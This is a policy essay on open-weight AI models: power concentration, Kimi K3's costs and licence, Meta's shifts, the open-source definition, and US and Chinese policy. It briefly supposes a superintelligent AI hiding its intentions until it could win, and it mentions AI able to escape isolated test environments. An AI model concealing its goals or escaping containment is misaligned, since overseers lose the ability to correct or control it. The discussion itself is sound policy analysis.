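1. Governments and voters resist paying to prevent a disaster, but react strongly after a small one.
2. People who fear a disaster should therefore push for early restrictions only if the first warning would come too late.
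3. A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win, so that danger can't wait.
4. Criminals with open models will give plenty of warning. Hacking might cost billions of dollars, but the government would act long before the internet collapsed.
5. AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one, and the government would then ban open models.

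He adds that supporters of open weights are too strong to beat now, and that fighting them would waste influence needed to address the danger of superintelligence. He also thinks they have a point, because open weights may decide whether people own their AI or depend on a few companies. He would therefore give defenders a chance to prove him wrong.

On biology, he is reassured by Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, where the median number of deaths is zero. But a median is almost no guide to the worst case, which is what matters here. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and anthrax, unlike a pandemic virus, doesn't spread from person to person.

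Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own view is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI is only a little dangerous. If attempts happen at random, r times a year on average, and the period of mild danger lasts T years, the chance of no attempt in that period is e^(−rT). With one attempt every two years and a period of one year, that is about 61%, so there would probably be no attempt to serve as a warning. Alexander replies that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it made them ten times as common, the chance of no warning would fall below 1%. He offers no evidence about the rate of attempts, but he also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough.

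Even if the warning comes, people may not recognise it, because an attacker who uses a hosted model leaves records with the company, but one who runs an open model at home may leave nothing to show that AI helped. A ban would also come too late to stop a biologist who had already downloaded a dangerous model.

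## Whether open releases spread power

In 2015 Musk and Altman argued that publishing AI research would keep any one company from controlling the technology. People now usually make the same argument about releasing model weights, and it is one reason Alexander would leave open models alone for now. If work, medicine and news come to depend on AI, the owners of the capable models will have great influence over everyone else. The claim that open releases prevent this is a prediction that evidence can support or weaken.

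### What a downloaded copy protects people from

The owner of a closed model can switch it off. When Anthropic shut down its newest models in June 2026 to comply with a US government order, every customer lost access, regardless of use. Companies also retire old models, ban customers and go bankrupt. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it through all of these events.

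The owner of a closed model can also raise its price, because nobody else can sell the same model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains how open weights limited the price of R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. Any company with suitable chips could offer R1, so the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge. If the chips cost $1 per million tokens, a host that charges $5 will lose customers to one that charges $3, and the price will keep falling until it is not far above $1. People who stay with a closed model benefit too, since its owner knows they could leave.

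Companies can build on weights that their rivals publish. DeepSeek made the smaller versions of R1 by training Llama and Qwen models, from its competitors Meta and Alibaba, on R1's answers. This costs a small fraction of what it takes to train a model from scratch, so companies that could never afford to do that can still offer their own models.

Published weights also keep one company from deciding what a model may say. R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's line. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer such questions and published the result as R1 1776. Nobody outside OpenAI could retrain ChatGPT this way. If people come to learn about politics mostly from chatbots, the ability to change a model's answers may matter more than its price.

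The argument that open releases spread power depends on enough independent organisations being able to run a good model that an unhappy customer of one can switch to another. It doesn't require everyone to run a model at home. Millions of people use websites that run on Linux without ever having installed it.

A downloaded copy of a model protects people only while it is good enough to use, and better models appear every few months. Once their copy is no longer good enough, they depend on somebody publishing a new one.

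### What stays in a few hands

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against the argument in *Nature* in November 2024, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*. Whittaker runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and West co-directs the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and extend an open model. They deny that this reduces the concentration of power by itself, because a model is only one of the things a company needs:

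- Computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Nvidia sells most of them, and its programming system, CUDA, runs only on its own chips. Developers who can't buy enough usually rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
- Data. Collecting and cleaning text is expensive, and companies that publish weights often keep the data. NVIDIA (2026) lists the size, collection and labelling of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed.
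- Labour. People write example answers, rate a model's replies and label disturbing material, often for low wages. Publishing the weights gives outsiders none of that work to repeat or check.
- Distribution. Meta can put a new model in front of billions of people on Facebook and WhatsApp. A start-up with the same weights has to find its own customers.

Widder and colleagues add that openness can strengthen the companies at the top. The process goes roughly like this:

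1. A large company publishes a toolkit or a model.
2. Outsiders learn to use it, fix its faults and write tools that fit it.
3. The company takes the improvements into its own products and hires people who already know its system.
4. The outsiders still need chips and cloud services, and much of what they spend on these goes to the same few companies.

Meta's experience with PyTorch fits this well, since Zuckerberg told investors that its popularity made it easier to bring outside work into Meta's products. Ordinary software provides an earlier example. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, recalls that scholars once expected open source to lead to new, more cooperative kinds of economy, but the most profitable cloud companies built their services on it instead.

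The critique is right about training but less convincing as a case against open releases, because it mostly compares an industry with open models to a fairer industry that doesn't exist. The more useful comparison is with the same industry if every capable model were closed. Amazon and Nvidia would be just as strong, and customers would have fewer models to choose from.

The past two years also suggest that a newcomer can reach the top of AI development if large companies pay for its chips. Moonshot AI was founded in 2023, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* puts the company's Kimi K3 model very near the best closed models when it came out. Moonshot had raised more than $2 billion in May 2026, and its backers include the large cloud company Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*.

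### Who can run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot trained it to work with four-bit weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The number format adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The files that Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded came to 1.56 terabytes, presumably because Moonshot stored some parts of the model more precisely.

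Memory is a bigger obstacle than calculation. K3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that it consists largely of blocks of weights called experts. It uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it calculates with only about 104 billion weights. But the next token may use any of the 896, so the chips have to hold them all in memory, along with the conversation itself.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a popular program for running models, says K3 "can barely fit" on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Hyperstack got it working on 32 H100s, an older chip still, at a rent of $64 an hour. Enthusiasts are looking for cheaper ways. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user estimated that 16 linked desktop machines would do it for about $100,000, though that user had not yet got K3 running on them.

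| Equipment | Memory in gigabytes | Rough cost | Can it hold K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one good graphics card | 24 | A few thousand dollars | No |
| 16 linked Nvidia DGX Spark desktops | 2,048 | $100,000 to buy | Yes, but slowly |
| Server with eight B300 chips | 2,304 | Several hundred thousand dollars to buy | Barely |
| 32 rented H100 chips | 2,560 | $64 an hour, or $560,000 a year | Yes |

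Buying or renting the chips makes sense only for someone who uses them heavily. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so the $64 hourly rent for Hyperstack's 32 chips would buy about 4.3 million tokens from Moonshot. To match that price, a customer renting the chips has to produce nearly 1,200 tokens per second, or somewhat fewer once Moonshot's charge for input is counted. At the 118 tokens per second that vLLM measured for a single user on newer chips, one person would generate about $6 worth of output in an hour. A bank with hundreds of employees using K3 at once might save money this way, but a dentist's office wouldn't.

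So governments, cloud providers, big companies and some universities can run K3, and nearly everybody else has to rent it. Renting an open model is still different from renting a closed one if many companies offer it, which depends partly on the licence. Moonshot AI lets organisations of any size use K3 internally for free. Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement if their revenue is above $20 million. Interconnected, a newsletter about AI, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Moonshot's previous model, K2, had a looser licence, and the only extra condition was that very large products had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026).

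According to Reuters, Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. A host that keeps only 70 cents of each dollar must charge at least about 1.43 times its costs to break even, so competition among such hosts could not push the price below that level without losses. K3's users could still choose among several hosts, but Moonshot would take a share from all of the big ones.

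A smaller model better illustrates what open weights can do for individuals. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes one with 816 billion weights, which would take up around 400 gigabytes at four bits each. It runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. These are expensive for a household, but a law firm or a school could easily afford them, and nobody could take the model away.

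### Why companies give models away

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky applied this idea to the software industry, writing that smart companies try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. His examples included IBM, which was spending heavily on open source software because it earned its money from consulting.

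AI works the same way. Suppose a business will pay $10 for a job that needs both a model and some chips. If the model's owner charges $6, the chip seller can get at most $4. If the model is free, the chip seller can ask for as much as $10. Nvidia and the cloud companies that rent out chips therefore gain from good free models, whoever makes them.

Zuckerberg set out Meta's version of this reasoning in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published in July 2024 with the Llama 3.1 models. He compared Llama to Linux, which started behind the closed versions of Unix and overtook them. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and said he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If many developers adopted Llama, Meta would benefit from their tools and improvements. Giving it away cost Meta little, he wrote, because "selling access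 to AI models isn't our business model". Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising.

Zuckerberg also says in the letter that open models will keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. But his argument about safety is that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions with more computing power will be able to hold back bad actors with less. He is probably right that the larger institutions would have the advantage, but the safety of open models then depends on the concentration of computing power that Widder and colleagues criticize.

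Foster calls this kind of behaviour "strategic market openness" and expects it to last, because it follows from companies' competition to lead in AI. He thinks the leading firms keep most of their power, but that other firms can gain a lot even from partly open models, which cut their costs and help them learn the technology. He thinks this may eventually let some of them catch up.

### Llama's terms and Meta's turn

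Meta called Llama open source but kept some control through its licence. Any organisation whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask for permission, which in practice meant a few giants such as Google. Fortune (2023) reported that the licence also forbade people to use Llama 2 to improve other companies' language models. Meta later dropped that ban, and the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allowed developers to use Llama to train another model as long as they put "Llama" at the start of its name.

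The Llama 3.2 terms also weaken the claim that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, and they must then delete the model. The licence ends automatically for anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their copyright or patents, so an author who built a business on Llama would lose the right to use it by suing Meta over training data. Meta can't delete the model from people's computers, and it may not own a copyright in the weights, but a careful company would still comply.

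In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its expensive new AI group, but did not release the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy, and the company's shares rose 6%.

Meta then partly returned to open releases. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models distilled from Muse Spark, along with Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay in favour of American open models. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On 12 October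 Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed, and three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as promised. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

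Security may well be part of the explanation. But Zuckerberg's reason for openness in 2024 was that Meta didn't sell access to models. It now does, through a Model API that lets other companies' programs use its models. A cloud company that hosts the same weights is now a competitor, and the licence for Muse Spark Open reflects this. Any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek, by contrast, uses permissive licences that let anyone host its models for profit.

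Meta's record suggests that companies publish weights when they are behind or earn their money elsewhere, and withhold them when a model is both strong and for sale. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it published gpt-oss but kept its best models closed. This makes open releases a less dependable check on power, because a company that takes the lead has a reason to stop publishing. The problem is smaller while several companies are behind and trying to win customers from the leader.

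### Who may say "open source"

The Open Source Initiative began working on a definition of open-source AI in 2022, consulted widely, and published the first version in October 2024. According to Paris and colleagues, it largely adapts the definition of open-source software. Developers must release the code, the weights and information about the data, on terms that let anyone study, modify and share the system and use it for any purpose. Llama fails because its licence restricts who may use it and for what. Moonshot's K3 also fails, because the company limits commercial hosting and discloses almost nothing about its data. When the initiative tested the definition, the models that passed included EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo.

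The dispute about training data is over what "information" developers must provide. The definition requires enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including a description of any data the developer can't share, but it doesn't require the developer to publish the data. Supporters of this compromise point to cases such as a model trained on patients' records, which nobody could lawfully publish. Under a stricter rule, a hospital could never release such a model as open source, even if it published everything else.

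Critics reply that nobody can check a description of a dataset without seeing the data. Thiel found the abuse images in LAION's dataset because LAION had published its list of links, and he could not have found them from a summary such as "images from the web". Published data also helps competitors, who would otherwise have to collect their own, so the critics seem to have the better argument about power. But competitors still need money to use the data, and retraining Olmo 3 would cost millions of dollars.

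Meta said it disagreed with the definition and kept calling its models open source. Critics call this open-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University, scored more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation, licence and access. Many of the models described as open source by their makers offered little beyond the weights, and the makers disclosed least about the data used for training and fine-tuning. Small organisations often did better than large ones. BLOOM's instruction-following version ranked near the top, and Meta's Llama models ranked near the bottom.

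The term "open source" has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that such an exemption would reward companies for claiming the label.

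The European Commission has since made it harder to qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Its July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. Neither Llama's licence nor K3's would qualify. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, as TechCentral.ie points out. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly four times that.

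So the exemption is now worth little to the biggest developers, but the label still helps them politically, because a company asking to be left alone sounds better if it appears to be defending volunteers. Widder and colleagues make this complaint about lobbying in general. A firm definition is probably the easiest remedy, because it lets lawmakers protect EleutherAI without also protecting Meta.

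### Prices and switching

Falling prices are the best evidence for open releases. According to Business Standard's (2026) account of Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report, running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost around $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. In that account, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for openness, credits open models with much of the decline. Better chips and methods would have cut costs anyway, so openness accounts for at most part of the fiftyfold drop.

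Sudden price cuts are better evidence than gradual ones, because chips improve too slowly to explain them. In May 2024, DeepSeek released a cheap open model, and Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97% later that month. DeepSeek's R1 put similar pressure on prices for reasoning models. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, a model of about the same ability.

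K3 has been less of a bargain. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, well under half of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* stresses that the company didn't price K3 as a discount substitute. R1's low price depended on anyone being able to host it, and K3's licence takes that right away from the larger hosts. If other developers copy Moonshot's terms, as Meta more or less has, open weights will do less to hold prices down.

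Firms try open models more often than they rely on them. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put them into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla says that companies such as Microsoft and Uber are rethinking how much they depend on paid closed tools as their bills grow. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Mozilla's own post reports more than 950 respondents, while Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, reports 1,494.

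Larger companies can afford far more chips than small ones, but they were hardly more likely to put open models into production, which suggests that computing power is not the only barrier. The research firm that ran the survey blames missing tools and support. These gaps are easier to fix than a shortage of chips, and cloud companies can sell the tools and support needed to fill them.

### A third of the work for four per cent of the money

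Mozilla's most quoted finding is that open models account for about a third of real-world AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. If both figures are right, a token from an open model brings in about a twelfth as much revenue as a token from a closed one (4/33 compared with 96/67).

Open models' share of the work is uncertain. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report but puts that share at 20% of usage by tokens, which would make the difference in earnings sixfold instead of twelvefold. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its users are comparing models and are more likely than most people to pick a cheap open one. OpenRouter's data also leaves out the millions of people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. By June 2026 the five models that processed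 the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, but closed models still received more requests.

The data also undercounts open models. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers pays nothing for the model and sends no traffic through OpenRouter, so neither its usage nor its savings are recorded. The true share of work done by open models is unknown, and the one-third figure describes usage on OpenRouter better than usage worldwide.

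The low revenue is good news for users, because a closed monopoly would have charged them much more for the same work. Some of the revenue gap also comes from closed models doing harder jobs. Carey reports that the best open model in Mozilla's comparison scored 67.9% on a demanding test of computer work, against 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap on that test soon closed, since NVIDIA lists a score of 88.3 for K3.

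This is bad for developers, because 4% of the revenue won't pay for the next model. The rest has to come from investors, governments or a company with another business to protect, and they then hold the power. Moonshot's licence, which demands a share of cloud revenue, looks like an attempt to avoid this dependence. It makes the company's open models less open, but it might also allow the company to keep publishing them.

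Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, thinks the contest has already moved from models to what developers call the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do. With the same open weights, one developer can build a telephone scam and another an advice line for patients. He compares closed harnesses to modern tractors, which farmers own but can't repair without the manufacturer's software. A company that keeps years of a customer's records and habits in its own format can be very hard to leave, even if it lets the customer swap models.

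Krikorian's employer has a stake in open tools, and he doesn't measure how many customers have got stuck this way. But customers got stuck the same way with older software, and open weights do nothing to prevent it. He advises companies to store what their AI remembers in a format they can move, and to keep a second model ready. A small business would probably have to pay someone else to do that.

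## Openness as national policy in China and the United States

The cypherpunks published code so that no government could take it back. Since 2025, the Chinese and American governments have both promoted AI models that anyone can download, each hoping other countries will build on models from its own country. This government support began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose founder had his own reasons for giving models away.

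### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with profits from High-Flyer, the computer-trading hedge fund in Hangzhou where he made his fortune. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that good models would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

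Liang had explained his reasoning six months earlier in an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He thought secrecy protects a company only briefly, since OpenAI's hadn't stopped others from catching up. He saw a team that keeps learning as the lasting advantage. He also said that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work, and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Merton similarly described scientists as giving away their findings in return for recognition.

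His other reason was that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from applications of foreign inventions, and he said it was time for them to contribute instead of freeriding. He argued that Nvidia owed its lead to a Western community of engineers who could see the next technology coming, while China's chip makers had to work from second-hand information. He thought Chinese AI needed a community like that, and that building one mattered more than keeping secrets.

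Liang said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same interview, that copying a technology takes time and money, because a published method saves rivals some of that time and money. But DeepSeek could accept this more easily than most companies because it didn't yet need to make money from its models. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved from open to closed, Liang said that DeepSeek would not.

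So far Liang has kept his word. DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting Liang held with investors in 2026. The company earns most of its money from businesses that use the models on its servers. Liang expects China to push down the price of AI by producing it in bulk, as it did with manufactured goods, and he seems to assume that future systems will be open. Musk and Altman defended openness in 2015 as a protection against dangerous AI, but the dangers of AI never came up at Liang's meeting.

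DeepSeek has also taken outside money for the first time. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself and 1 billion from a state AI investment fund, according to Sinocism (2026). The state fund contributed about 2% of the round, far too little to control the company, but the Chinese government can influence DeepSeek without owning shares.

### How the Chinese government took it up

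Chinese officials had shown an interest in open source before R1. The 2021 five-year plan was the first to mention it. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and one with President Xi Jinping the following month. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and lecturers' evaluations. The reformers at JMLR had wanted similar rewards in 2007.

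Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe two shocks that came before China's wave of open-weight models. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese laboratories had to catch up with less hardware and little reputation abroad. Publishing weights helped with the lack of reputation, because a foreign company that wouldn't send its data to a server in China could run the model on its own machines.

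The approach won many users. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*, Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use on OpenRouter at the end of 2024 to 30% over the course of 2025. The Atlantic Council calls this a share of global use, but OpenRouter's customers are too unusual to represent users worldwide. The report's finding that Chinese open models overtook American ones in Hugging Face downloads during 2025 is stronger evidence.

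The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress, presents open AI as a strategy that reinforces China's industrial dominance. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, two House committee chairmen wrote that the Chinese government had explicitly said that spreading open-weight models served its interests. This is a fair account of Chinese policy now, but it explains less well how the models came to be open. Liang committed to openness in mid-2024, when his company was little known and officials had given him no obvious reason to do so.

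### The American answer in 2025

In July 2024, before R1's release, the US Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights and recommended monitoring for new risks instead. R1 gave officials another reason to promote open weights. At a House hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, warned that if China took the lead in open-weight models, it might end up leading the world's AI infrastructure (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025).

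Eleven days after R1 came out, Altman had already written in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the company's highest priority.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, argued that open models have geostrategic value because they could become the world's standard in some kinds of business and research, and that the leading ones should therefore be American. It let developers decide whether to publish their models, as a techno-libertarian would want. But it also proposed that the government test Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's line and help start-ups and academics get computing power.

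On 5 August OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019 (Yang, 2025, *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China*). The Apache licence lets anyone use them commercially. OpenAI had delayed the release for worst-case tests, so the timing wasn't simply a response to the plan. But Altman described the models in the plan's terms, as American technology that reflected democratic values and that the world could build on. In 2015 he had worried that one company would have powerful AI and everyone else would not, and now he was also concerned with which country's AI everyone would have.

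### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking of how well models code websites, the first Chinese model to do so, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The next day Xi told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans because AI was advancing fast.

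The American reaction was hostile. On 22 July the head of the White House science office said Moonshot might have used a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale and trained on chips it had no right to obtain, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Reports followed that Trump's advisers were considering a ban on Chinese open models.

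Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that it doesn't mention China or Moonshot. The letter begins with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. According to the letter, their work now supports most of the internet, the US military and generations of American entrepreneurs.

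This history is selective. Nobody used the term "open source" for software in this sense until 1998. The signatories left out Stallman, the leading pioneer of the 1980s, who cared more about users' freedom than about better software. Several signatories earn most of their money from closed software. The movement was also not especially American, since Torvalds started Linux as a student in Helsinki.

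The signatories asked policymakers for four things:

- more computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- public investment in shared datasets, tools and tests;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models;
- laws against unlawful copying that leave ordinary distillation alone.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), called the last request, support for distillation, the letter's one surprising note. It became more surprising when OpenAI and Google signed, because both companies had begun sharing information with Anthropic that spring to detect rivals who distill their models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They could sign consistently only because the letter separates distillation as a technique from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" without saying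 where one ends and the other begins.

By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Nvidia's letter, including Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that principle explained their support. OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers of Nvidia, are trying to depend on it less, so companies that run open models could become more important buyers of its chips. Replit, which sells a coding service and doesn't make its own leading model, can cut its costs with Chinese models. OpenAI had just spent weeks working with the government before it could release a model, and may have feared more interference.

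These motives don't make the arguments wrong, and some signatories, including EleutherAI and Hugging Face, were publishing models well before doing so was seen as patriotic. But the letter is weak evidence of a commitment to openness, because it doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Google and OpenAI could sign it and still keep their best models closed.

### Anthropic's three alternatives

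Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that didn't sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agreed that a ban would protect American companies from competition but said this had never been his aim.

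His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its army and police. His second fear is misuse by criminals and terrorists. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help with that either, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead.

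The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. Amodei reasons that stronger models need more computing power and that China can make few advanced chips, so its laboratories can't overtake American ones without American hardware. Liang gave this some support in 2024, when he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem but the chip bans were. But in the leaked minutes he told investors that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", and Huawei, China's main chip designer, had allotted it 16,000 of its own. Amodei can answer that enforcement needs to improve. He doesn't discuss another drawback, which is that the controls give Chinese laboratories a reason to help build a domestic chip industry that would make the controls useless. Liang says that is why he buys from Huawei.

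The second measure is to deter industrial-scale distillation. Amodei says that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it helps Chinese laboratories partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports critics' replies that distillation is a standard part of AI development and that Anthropic is an awkward accuser because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, particularly for the writers, but it doesn't show that a company should be free to collect a rival's outputs through fake accounts, and the letter's signatories didn't claim that it should.

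The two sides were fairly close on distillation, since both wanted targeted rules. They differed more over his third measure, mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, and over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

### What the two governments did next

Instead of a ban, the White House prepared a voluntary framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models before release, under an executive order of 2 June. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The article's headline and opening suggest a narrower exemption, for cheaper models that are less capable than the best closed ones. The White House had not published the framework's text when the article appeared on 5 August.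 A complete exemption would cover even an American open model as capable as K3, while a narrow one would mostly cover weak models.

Officials were not eager to subsidise open models either. On 20 August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

In Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify and help remove obstacles to using American open models. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the department would also have to assess whether models from foreign adversaries censor content, have security flaws or help with weapons, and publicly compare them with American models. The bill wouldn't require any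 developer to test or publish a model.

Other officials tried to make Chinese models less attractive. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped to discourage companies from using the models without imposing new restrictions, but it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. According to the same report, a US government website had used one of Alibaba's models to help people search proposed federal regulations.

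On 20 November the two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and that Anysphere built the main model of its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that they did not establish that this use had led to any cyberattack or leak. Anysphere has nevertheless told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

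Uren (2026) finds the report vague about security but praises its proposal for a national programme to build American open-weight models. The government would supply computing power and shared tests, buy the resulting models, and arrange lawful access to the best American models for training, which amounts to licensed distillation. Another House bill would have the government consider sanctions on Chinese companies for unauthorised distillation, so the United States could end up subsidising American developers for using the same technique it penalises Chinese companies for using. The companies that make the best American models would probably object to subsidised distillation of their models.

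The Chinese government began to hedge on openness. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a laboratory would need a licence to send a model abroad if the model was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on some public measure. No Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. K3 and three others had passed the threshold for weights.

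The rules would not cover weights that are already public, and the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for new open releases. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects open releases to continue, with officials mainly monitoring them, but notes that the licences have no procedure yet and that the ministry could later use them to delay or block a release. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, but Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

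A stricter part of the draft would forbid exporting AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code or escaping from isolated test environments. If the ban applied to model weights, it could prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing a successor to GLM-5.3 with these abilities. China would then have a firmer limit on dangerous open releases than the United States, whose voluntary framework reportedly excludes them.

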